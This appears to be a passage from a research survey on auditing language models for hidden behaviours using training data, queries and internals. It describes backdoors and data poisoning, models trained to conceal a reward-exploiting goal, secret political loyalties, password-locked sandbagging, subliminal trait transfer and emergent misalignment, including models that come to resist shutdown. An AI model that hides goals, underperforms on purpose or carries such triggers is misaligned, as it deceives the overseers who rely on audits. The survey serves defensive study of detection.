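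Khilar committed to a written procedure before creating the triggers for the main test. The procedure found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with roughly 350 million weights each. A version that only decides whether a backdoor exists raised no false alarms on six clean models, but a detector that wrongly flags a third of clean models would also pass that test about 9 percent of the time. Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion weights. Khilar also shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it, so a negative result doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

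Among detectors that run the model, Khilar cites one as having the best current result. It caught 36 of 41 "sleeper agents", which are language models trained to behave well until a trigger appears, with no false positives. The detector generates text under 510 different settings and looks for tokens that attract unusual attention inside the network.

An auditor who has only the data and a chat account can't use any of these methods. The shop could run Khilar's detector itself and share the result, if it has the weights of the general-purpose model it started from. The auditor would then have to trust that the shop had tested the right model.

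### Learning the organisers' habits

A detector that does well in a contest may have learned how the organisers plant backdoors instead of what backdoors have in common. Testing on hidden models doesn't prevent this, because they are made with the same recipe as the training models. Reese and colleagues checked for this problem by running detectors from three TrojAI image rounds on each other's models. One team's detectors did well on the last round but poorly on the first two, although all three used similar image classifiers. Other detectors were sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data.

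The organisers' selection of models can have the same effect. In the language-model round, they included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. Four teams had a perfect AUC of 1.00. When the evaluators ran these detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a question-answering round, the same kind of change typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05. The language-model comparison was very small, so it shows that such a large drop can happen but not how common it is.

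One way to address this is to vary the recipe and give entrants less to learn from. TrojAI kept adding new tasks and triggers, and in some later rounds entrants received just one clean and one backdoored model. Most teams adapted their methods to work with few or no backdoored examples. One team's later image detectors also did well on some of the earlier rounds. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, though the gains did not always extend to the final holdout models.

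Another reply is to avoid training on planted backdoors. In 2020, Xiang and colleagues objected that real auditors don't have labelled examples of backdoored models. Their method needs only clean data or clean models, as do CBD and Khilar's detector. These methods can't learn the organisers' habits from planted examples, but each still assumes something about triggers, for example that they are small changes or particular words. Khilar fixed the procedure before making the test triggers, which is a useful safeguard against adjusting the detector until it finds them. However, Khilar designed both the detector and the triggers, so a test with somebody else's triggers would be stronger evidence.

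### Natural triggers in clean models

Contests also need to label some models as clean, but a model can have a working trigger that nobody planted, such as the tennis ball in ImageNet. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for such triggers in 56 ordinary models from the internet. They found 315, with at least one in every model, while existing scanners found at most 65. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9 percent of the picture caused 94 percent of 50,000 test images to be assigned to the same wrong class. In a film-review sentiment classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90 percent of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute these triggers mainly to the training data, with some influence from the architecture and training method.

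A detector that finds one of these triggers has found a real weakness, but a contest counts it as a false positive. TrojAI's evaluators tested how much this affected their scores. They searched traffic-sign classifiers from a 2022 round for small patches that would act like the planted triggers. In backdoored models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. No other patch of the same kind worked more than 80 percent of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that their labels were sound and that planted triggers were effectively a different class of attack.

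That reply works for the contest but may not extend to other models. The organisers had trained the contest's classifiers to resist adversarial changes so that planted triggers would stand out. The natural trigger that Tao and colleagues found in an ordinary classifier worked 94 percent of the time, and its patch was about a fifth the size of a planted one they compared it with. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a trigger's strength or small size that somebody planted it.

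Since people can exploit natural triggers too, many auditors may do better to report any trigger that works and leave its origin open. Trigger inversion suits this because it produces a suspected trigger that the client can try, while a weight classifier gives only a probability. Tao and colleagues also removed the natural triggers they studied by retraining the models, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

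## How much does reading the training data help to find a hidden behaviour?

Most of the detectors in the contests need a suspect model's weights, but the shop's auditor has only the 50,000 conversations and a chat account. One way to measure how much the conversations help is to repeat an audit many times with and without them. People can't do this because they know the answer after the first attempt, but an AI auditor can start each audit with no memory of earlier attempts.

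Egler, Schulman and Carlini ran this experiment on fine-tuned models in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025). Some AI companies keep a model's weights but let customers pay to have it fine-tuned on a dataset they upload, and a malicious customer can use this service to remove the model's safeguards. The researchers made eight harmful fine-tunes and five benign ones from OpenAI's GPT models. Several of the harmful ones refused ordinary harmful requests and complied only when a request was written in a code or included a certain instruction or trigger. Their training examples each looked harmless on their own, and OpenAI's content filter flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets.

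The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025. Depending on the setting, it could use some or all of these tools:

- view the training data one example at a time
- get a summary of the whole dataset from another model, which read it 100 examples at a time
- send messages to both the original and the fine-tuned model
- run a standard test of 330 harmful requests
- run an adapted version of that test, for example with a trigger added to every request
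- run Python code

It ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. In each setting it audited each of the 13 models 20 times.

| Tools | Detected at 1% FPR | Detected at 5% FPR | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard test | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data, queries | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, queries, standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
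| Data, queries, summary | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, queries, adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Data, queries, adapted test, summary | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| Data, queries, adapted test, summary, Python | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The auditor did little better than guessing when it could only query the model, but much better when it could only read the training data. Reading the data doesn't give it a transcript of the model misbehaving, though, so a high risk score based on the data alone is only a suspicion.

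### From the data to the right question

The data helps mainly because it shows the auditor what to ask. In one audit, the auditor read three training examples and worked out the code they used. It then wrote a harmful request in that code and sent it to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The original model replied that the message seemed scrambled, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same code. An auditor without the data would have had to guess the code.

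The shop's auditor could do the same with the blue heron. If the few conversations that mention one all end in a refund, the auditor can add the phrase to a request for a refund that the policy forbids and see what the model does. The adapted test applies this idea to hundreds of requests. Replacing the standard test with the adapted one raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 1.9 to 45.3 percent.

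An auditor can have the training data without having read most of it. In one of the harmful datasets, only ten of 1,000 examples served the attack. Audits lasted about 20 steps, so an auditor who read one random example at every step would probably have missed all ten. Egler and colleagues found that the summary tool, which covers the whole dataset, led the auditor to this attack.

The hardest fine-tune to detect was trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model. Nothing in the numbers points to a harmful behaviour, so the auditor had little to follow up. Training data can be hard to judge even when it is ordinary text. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning researchers who were asked to predict a dataset's side effects were right in 63 percent of trials, against 50 percent for guessing.

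### Why extra tools sometimes lowered the score

Letting the auditor query the model as well as read the data reduced the AUC from 0.849 to 0.788. The extra tools also gave the auditor more ways to find fault with benign models, and some of the faults were real. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or helpful. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and a capable auditor can get many benign models to misbehave. Natural triggers caused the same problem in the backdoor contests, where a detector could lose points for finding a weakness that nobody had planted.

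Other false alarms came from the auditor's misjudgements. It gave high scores to a model trained on facts about proteins and disease because it thought the data contained false medical information. It could also fixate on a few examples early in an audit and interpret everything afterwards based on them.

The figures at a 1 percent false positive rate are also fragile because each setting had only 100 benign audits, so 1 percent is a single false alarm. If the audits were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.4 percent. But they covered only five models, so they were not independent. An auditor who flagged none of five benign models could still flag up to 45 percent of others, at 95 percent confidence. Egler and colleagues also used the same audits to choose the threshold that gave the 1 percent rate, so it may give more false alarms on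 new models.

In the last two rows of the table, adding Python appears to raise detection at a 1 percent false positive rate from 4.2 to 56.2 percent, yet the AUC doesn't change and detection at a 5 percent rate barely moves. Without Python, at least one benign audit scored as high as the highest harmful one, and a few such scores are enough to sharply reduce detection at the 1 percent rate. The ranking of the larger tool sets is therefore unreliable. The gap between queries alone and data alone is much more reliable, because it is large at both false positive rates and in the AUC.

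### Pooling several audits

Since single audits vary so much, Egler and colleagues also had the auditor run ten, then gave the reports to a final auditor who could read the transcripts and investigate further. With only the data and queries, the pooled audits detected 49.4 percent of the harmful fine-tunes without a false alarm, compared with 5.6 percent for single audits. A single audit with these tools cost about a dollar, while the average fine-tune cost $120, so a company could afford to pool audits routinely.

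Pooling also helped, though by a smaller factor, in Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). Anthropic's agent had to discover a hidden goal planted in a model, using chat, tools for analysing the training data and tools for examining the model's internals. It succeeded in 13 percent of single attempts and 42 percent of pooled ones. Anthropic found that the tools for examining internals were key to success, as was a search of the training data by meaning instead of exact words. Anthropic had developed the agent on this same task, so its success rate may be lower on other models.

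### Training data as an answer key

The target in that game was a model trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, which is a model that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, and released both the new model and its training data. They trained it in three stages:

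1. The model trained on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or for unnecessary decimal places.
2. It trained on pairs of answers, with a preference for the answer that exploited more of the biases.
3. Another AI system tried to get the model to confess, and the researchers trained it to prefer answers that concealed the goal.

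Before the third stage, the model often talked about the biases under automated questioning. Afterwards it almost never confessed, even when the questioner knew the secret. Two indirect methods, which ask the model to write the user's side of a conversation or to continue a text about "the assistant", had occasionally worked on the original model (in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples) but failed on the new one. Concealment makes a large difference to such audits. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated agent caught all three saboteur models that had not been trained in concealment.

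The released documents explicitly describe what the questioning failed to uncover. Suppose an auditor notices that the model ends an explanation of photosynthesis by recommending documentaries. Searching the documents for film recommendations would turn up a description of the supposed bias, and the surrounding text would lead the auditor to the others. The auditor could then test each one with a few queries. This is an inference, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an audit with access to the data, but an auditor who read the documents would be very unlikely to miss the goal.

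How much the training data helps depends on which part of it an auditor gets. The researchers left five of the biases out of the second stage, but the finished model exploited those too. An auditor who read only the pairs of answers would have seen no examples of these five, although the documents describe them all.

Researchers can also use the training data as an answer key, by running a new auditing method on the model and checking its findings against the list of biases. But the audit is no longer a fair test for anyone who has seen the data, so an auditing game has to withhold it or treat access to it as a separate condition. The data is also unusually explicit about the biases. Some of the models in *AuditBench* learned their planted behaviours from similar documents, but few companies would train a model on written descriptions of its own faults.

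### Questioning and data monitoring on the same models

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested both approaches on the same models. They trained open models of three sizes to favour a particular politician by encouraging harmful acts, but only when a user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

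The auditors used five fixed methods of questioning and had different amounts of prior knowledge. Some knew only that a model might have a hidden goal or a secret loyalty, while others also knew what kind of user would set off the behaviour. Neither group made a confirmed detection in a total of 3,150 answers across seven models. Once auditors knew which politician to ask about, some methods worked up to 17 percent of the time, but never more than 3 percent on models whose harmful examples had been mixed with large amounts of ordinary data.

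An auditor could learn the politician's identity from the training data. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate how concerning random samples of 100 training conversations were, and it identified harmful examples even in the most diluted mix, where they made up about 3 percent of the data. A random sample of 100 conversations from that mix has a 96 percent chance of including at least one harmful example. The language model became less precise as the dilution increased. The harmful examples were also blatant when read, unlike those in Egler and colleagues' datasets.

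When both the politician and the kind of user were known, an automated auditor drew out the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of its audits of the three main models. But the smallest model gave similar answers in 70 percent of audits before any of this training. Even an auditor who knows what to ask should therefore put the same questions to the original model, as Egler and colleagues' auditor did.

### When queries are enough

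Queries alone can work very well on simpler models. In *Auditing Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models with a Large Language Model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. They planted one flaw, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed, in each of 24 copies. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits.

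These models are much easier to search than a language model. The auditor knew all 25 inputs and could vary one at a time. The flaws also affected many patients. For example, the subgroups with underestimated risk contained 6 to 13 percent of the training patients. Liu and Yang wrote a simple script for these kinds of flaw, and it found all 24.

The auditor also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed. Most of the failures described something in the model that was too small to count, but 15 percent of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. A client would have to verify every item on such a list.

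An auditor can also start with queries and turn to the data afterwards. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) introduces one tool that searches for unintended behaviours by querying a model and another that traces them to patterns in its training data. This approach suits behaviours that appear in ordinary use. For these, the data is more useful for explaining the behaviour than for finding it.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance without the data

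Access to a model's internals can sometimes replace access to its training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent reliably identified what a model had been fine-tuned for by comparing its internal activity with the original model's, and did much better than agents that could only chat with the model. In a game at the UK's AI Security Institute, an audit went badly when the auditors had the weights but neither the training data nor the original model.

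The game concerned sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. If a model sandbagged on tests for dangerous skills, its developer might release it with too few safeguards. For Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed unless the input contained a password:

- Cedar imitated a much weaker model on many kinds of task.
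- Oak underperformed only on computer-security puzzles that required tools.

The other three were benign, but two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. Oak had the same habit. A blue team had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging, and could compare them with a weak model it knew was benign.

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models of sandbagging and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. It put the chance that Yew, one of the benign models, was sandbagging at 95 percent. Yew was a copy of the team's own benign comparison model, with extra layers that made it look larger but did nothing. The team expected a model of that size to do better, so it took Yew's ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones.

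In a second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table includes results from after the game, when the researchers knew the answers.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Benign models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading test transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious failures | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Little improvement | Improved by 8 points | Some improved as much |
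| Probes for deception in the model's internals | Clear signal | No usable signal | False alarms from double negatives |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Full performance | Improved by about 35 points | Some improved by about 10 points, more on tic-tac-toe |
| Training on one correct answer from another test | Usually a large improvement | Almost no improvement | Some improved |
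| Training not to refuse requests | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

Training on a correct answer from the same test was the most effective method. For each test, the blue team took one problem that the suspect model did poorly on, had a stronger model solve it, and trained the suspect model on that solution many times. The team then measured how much the suspect model's accuracy rose on the whole test.

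Training on a single example worked better than questioning because it didn't depend on finding the password. Cedar's password was a string of meaningless special symbols that no auditor would have guessed, and under other prompts the model kept imitating a weaker model. But its stronger abilities were still in its weights. A single example rarely teaches a model a new skill, but it can be enough to make the model use one it already has. Oak underperformed on only one kind of task, and training on other tasks didn't change that, so the example had to come from the right test.

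The blue team used this method to catch Cedar and to clear one benign model. The team ran out of time to test the method on Oak's puzzles and lowered its suspicion of Oak, so it finished with two of the five right. The method also improved some benign models, which may simply have been performing below their full ability. Taylor and colleagues therefore consider the method more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. Models that sandbag for reasons of their own might also resist this training more than password-locked models do.

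The training data would probably have made the game much easier, but nobody ran the game with the data available to auditors. The red team had to train a model on examples with and without a password to make its behaviour depend on the password, so an auditor with the data might have noticed the password and tried it.

### Training as a way of asking

Outsiders can train a model without seeing its weights if the developer offers a fine-tuning service. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes using this to test for a suspected behaviour. The auditor fine-tunes the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but updates only a random part of the weights added for fine-tuning, typically 3 to 25 percent. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't.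 Updating all the added weights teaches the behaviour to both kinds of model, and updating too few teaches it to neither.

The measure is the ratio

R = (behaviour score after limited training) / (behaviour score after full training).

Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5 percent of the added weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for two behaviours that an extensive search of prompts had not found in the model. The method also distinguished five planted models from controls, which ten kinds of questioning had failed to do. It also worked on seven models from *AuditBench* with examples only related to the hidden behaviour. However, the researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly.

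The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but does have to guess the behaviour. If 40 of the shop's conversations show staff approving late refunds for nurses, the auditor could fine-tune the model on examples of late refunds in general and compare the result with that of the same training on an unrelated habit. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit, either with or without using the training data to choose what to test for.

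## Why is the training data not enough to predict what a model will do?

Reading the data helped the auditors in the last section because some examples revealed the hidden behaviour. In a very large training set, an auditor may never come across such examples. The data may not even contain any, because a model can learn things from its training data that no reader would find there.

### Finding 250 documents among millions

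Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model during pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant it, but 100 were not. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion training tokens.

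Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make an auditor's work much easier. If 0.1 percent of documents were poisoned, a random sample of 3,000 would include at least one with 95 percent probability, however large the training set was. If the attacker needs only 250 documents, the auditor has to read a fixed share of the training set, so the work grows with the data. An auditor who reads a random fraction f of the documents sees at least one of the 250 with probability

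1 − (1 − f)²⁵⁰.

This is 92 percent if the auditor reads 1 percent of the documents, and 22 percent if they read 0.1 percent.

One percent of the largest models' training text is 2.6 billion tokens, or more than 60 years of full-time reading for one person. Another language model could do the reading, but it would also have to recognise a poisoned document. If documents average 1,000 tokens, only two or three of the 2.6 million in the sample are poisoned, so even with a low false positive rate, most of the documents it flagged would be clean. Gibberish is fairly easy to look for, but documents that teach a subtler behaviour might read like any other web page.

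In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the same number of poisoned ones worked about as well. The shop's 50,000 conversations are within that range, but a language model can easily read all of them.

Finding poisoned documents doesn't prove that the finished model has a backdoor. In an experiment on a model with 6.9 billion weights, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

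### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An auditor could read every example and still miss a trait that the model will acquire. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, follow the design of the original experiment:

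1. Researchers instruct a language model, the "teacher", to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any answers that refer to cats.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

A student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favors a particular animal often names that animal too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open model with 7 billion weights mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training and in up to 50.4 percent afterwards. An auditor who read its training data would have found only three-digit numbers.

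Such experiments need a control, because preferences can change for other reasons. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the chance of naming an animal changed unpredictably even when the teacher had no preference, most of all for animals the model already named often. Blank and colleagues therefore trained a student on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction. That student's internal activity moved very little in the direction associated with each trait.

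The effect disappears under many conditions:

- **A different starting model.** Number lists rarely pass on a trait unless the teacher and student come from the same model.
- **Too few or too many trainable weights.** Nief and colleagues used LoRA, whose "rank" sets how many weights it adds. The student mentioned wolves in 1 percent of answers at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.
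- **A different system prompt.** This is the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. When the researchers removed it for testing, the figure for wolves never exceeded 13.1 percent.
- **A simpler training algorithm.** Blank and colleagues found that the effect needs an algorithm that adjusts the size of the updates separately for each weight. Other researchers have reported it without one, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.
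- **Ignoring a few tokens.** *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that most of the transfer depends on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving these out of training mostly removes it.

This list should not reassure an auditor much, because the same data can be harmless under one training recipe and not under another. Two Llama models showed almost no effect under the usual recipe, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports producing one in both, either by adding 16 random tokens to the system prompt or by training only the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers.

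### How numbers can carry a preference

Blank and colleagues explain the transfer with steering vectors. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations, and a steering vector is a fixed list that researchers can add to them to push the model towards a trait. The teacher's vector is

v = average over prompts x of [h(t, x) − h(n, x)],

where h(t, x) is the model's activations on x after the instruction to love cats, and h(n, x) is its activations on x after a neutral instruction.

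Adding this vector makes the model favour cats, and it also slightly changes which numbers the model picks, for reasons specific to that model. Filtering removes any mention of cats but leaves the bias in the numbers. The student can imitate that bias by learning the vector, and then it favours cats as well. In another model, the vector for cats would bias the numbers differently, so a student that started from another model doesn't learn the preference.

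Two experiments support this account. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the change that training had made along the student's own version of the vector, more than half of the preference disappeared. Some of it remained, so a single vector does not explain the whole preference.

The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between how often the vector made the original model name the animal and how often the trained student named it. Training had no effect for the four animals where the vector had none. But an auditor would need the original model's weights to make this forecast, and would have to know which traits to check.

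A student model may also acquire a trait that differs from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes develop a preference for something similar to what the teacher prefers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trait comes from a judge model that scores the student's answers but writes nothing the student reads. An auditor who had every text from that training but not the scores would lack the data that carried the trait.

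### Narrow training with broad effects

Sometimes the auditor can see that the training data is bad but would not expect the damage to spread so far. In the first demonstration of emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. When asked unrelated questions, the model then said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the reported rate of such answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20 percent on eight questions the original researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

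A model trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Another control used the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that this largely removed the broad misalignment, although the text of the two insecure-code datasets was nearly identical. An auditor who scanned only the code would have expected the same result from both.

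Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, comparing training on insecure code with training on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect in both of their training runs, and three others showed it in one. It appeared late in training, after the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early could avoid the effect and still keep at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. So even a correct reading of the data would not tell an auditor whether a particular model became misaligned, because that depends on the model's size and on when the developer stopped training.

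The form of the training examples matters too. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. This reduced misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but that the apparent reversal was largely due to a difference in response length.

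The effect can also persist after it seems to have disappeared. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies, including mixing in harmless data and further training on good behaviour. Models treated in these ways could pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original bad data. An auditor who has that data can write such prompts, so it is worth asking for even if the auditor can't use it to predict the result.

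### Why a narrow lesson might spread

One theory is that the model treats its training data as evidence about the kind of author who would write it, and then answers other questions as that author would. Insecure code without a warning suggests a careless or malicious author, but the same code in a security course suggests a teacher.

Nadaf looked for such an author inside an open model with 14 billion weights, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful. The differences in the model's activations pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning the model on bad data made 27.7 percent of its answers misaligned, but none were misaligned when Nadaf blocked these directions during fine-tuning. Blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. When Nadaf added the directions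 to the original model without fine-tuning it, up to 45.4 percent of its answers were misaligned.

This is strong evidence that the directions matter in that model. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment does not separate the broad effect from the narrow one. The model was also a poor example of the original finding. It gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time after training on the educational version.

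Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model takes on a new persona. If it did, they argue, it should misbehave on all kinds of prompts, but their models misbehaved most on prompts that resembled the training data. When they extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. Both theories may be partly right, since a model could have a general direction for recklessness that some datasets affect much more than others. In that case, an auditor could not predict a dataset's effect from the direction alone.

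### Examples that are harmless on their own

Insecure code is visibly flawed, but other datasets have unwanted effects even though nothing in them is objectionable. For example, training on outdated names of birds made a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century. Ye and colleagues also mention a case that arose by accident, in which a dataset for teaching business skills made Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model.

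Ye and colleagues used an automated search to collect 6,575 such datasets, most with about 150 questions and answers. Each makes a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

The machine-learning researchers who did little better than chance at predicting these effects were choosing from a list of the eight behaviours. GPT-5.6, a language model from 2026, was right in 86 percent of trials. But most of the datasets had several effects, so more than one answer could be correct, and 67 percent of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown. Somebody who always gave that answer would have been right about two-thirds of the time. If only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counts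 as correct, GPT-5.6 scored 57 percent and the researchers 21 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Language models can therefore find signs in the data that people miss, at least when they have a short list to choose from.

These effects are often small, and some did not recur when the researchers trained a model on the same data again. But 72 percent of the datasets in the collection had the same effect on all five other models that Ye and colleagues tried, including one eight times as large. The figure was 53 percent for the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict.

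So an auditor who can't see the weights can also fine-tune an open model on the shop's conversations and test that model. The result would be a useful warning, though not a measurement of the shop's own model. The test would probably miss a trait that another model had passed on through unrelated text, unless the shop had started from the same open model.

### Forecasting without training

Training a model to see a dataset's effect is expensive, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to forecast it. Most of these methods run the data through the starting model and examine its activations or gradients, which requires the starting model's weights but not the finished model's. The shop's auditor could use them if the general-purpose model has open weights.

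Li and colleagues forecast which prompts emergent misalignment will affect most. They average the starting model's activations over the training prompts, then measure each test prompt's distance from that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and later misalignment was −0.73, so closer prompts usually got more misaligned answers. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported each model's best-performing layer, so a forecast for a single prompt would probably be less accurate. The method also starts from data already known to cause misalignment, and it ranks prompts rather than predicting whether a new dataset is dangerous.

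*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations on test prompts before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. Nadaf instead used the direction of the first training step to predict how much more probable misaligned answers to each prompt would become over the next 375 steps. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, mostly because answers to some prompts were easier to shift than others, whichever dataset the model trained on. The forecast is therefore of little use for judging whether one dataset is worse than another.

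In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to forecast the size of the effect. They average the starting model's activations over the training examples, multiply the average by a number α, and add the result to the model's activations while it answers test questions. The table shows how often an open model with 14 billion weights named a target as its favourite. The training examples did not mention the targets.

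| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast was in the right direction but far too low, and the New York forecast was in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data had lowered the New York figure to 0.8 percent, so the fall came from fine-tuning itself, an effect the method does not simulate. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of values of α and reported the best result, but an auditor would have to choose α without knowing the answer. Still, a keyword search and a language model that read the examples both found nothing, so even a rough forecast was an improvement.

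An auditor worried about a particular trait, such as dishonesty, could instead find the direction that represents it inside the model and measure how far the training examples point that way. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these directions form early in training and can still steer the finished assistant, so an auditor might be able to use a direction from an earlier version of a model. But their persistence does not show how accurately they predict the effect of new data, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that a direction found with one dataset can give misleading predictions on another.

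Influence estimates predict how a model's behaviour would change if the developer deleted a single training example or gave it more weight. They usually require gradients from a model that has trained on the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes a sensible test of these estimates. Researchers delete, reweight or rewrite the examples with the highest estimates, retrain the model, and check whether its behaviour changes in the predicted direction. They then do the same with matched random examples. If the random examples change the behaviour just as much, the estimates have not identified examples with unusual influence.

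### Putting a hidden trait into words

All these forecasts require somebody to choose the behaviour or the test questions first. Hu and colleagues have a method, SALVE, that can name a trait nobody has thought of. Suppose a teacher with the instruction s* wrote the data. Let L(s) be the starting model's average loss on the data when it has the instruction s. Then

L(s) = constant + D(s*, s),

where D measures how different the model's answers are under the two instructions, and is zero if they are the same. The true instruction therefore gives the lowest loss, at least with unlimited and unfiltered data. In principle, an auditor can recover it by searching for the instruction under which the model best predicts its training data.

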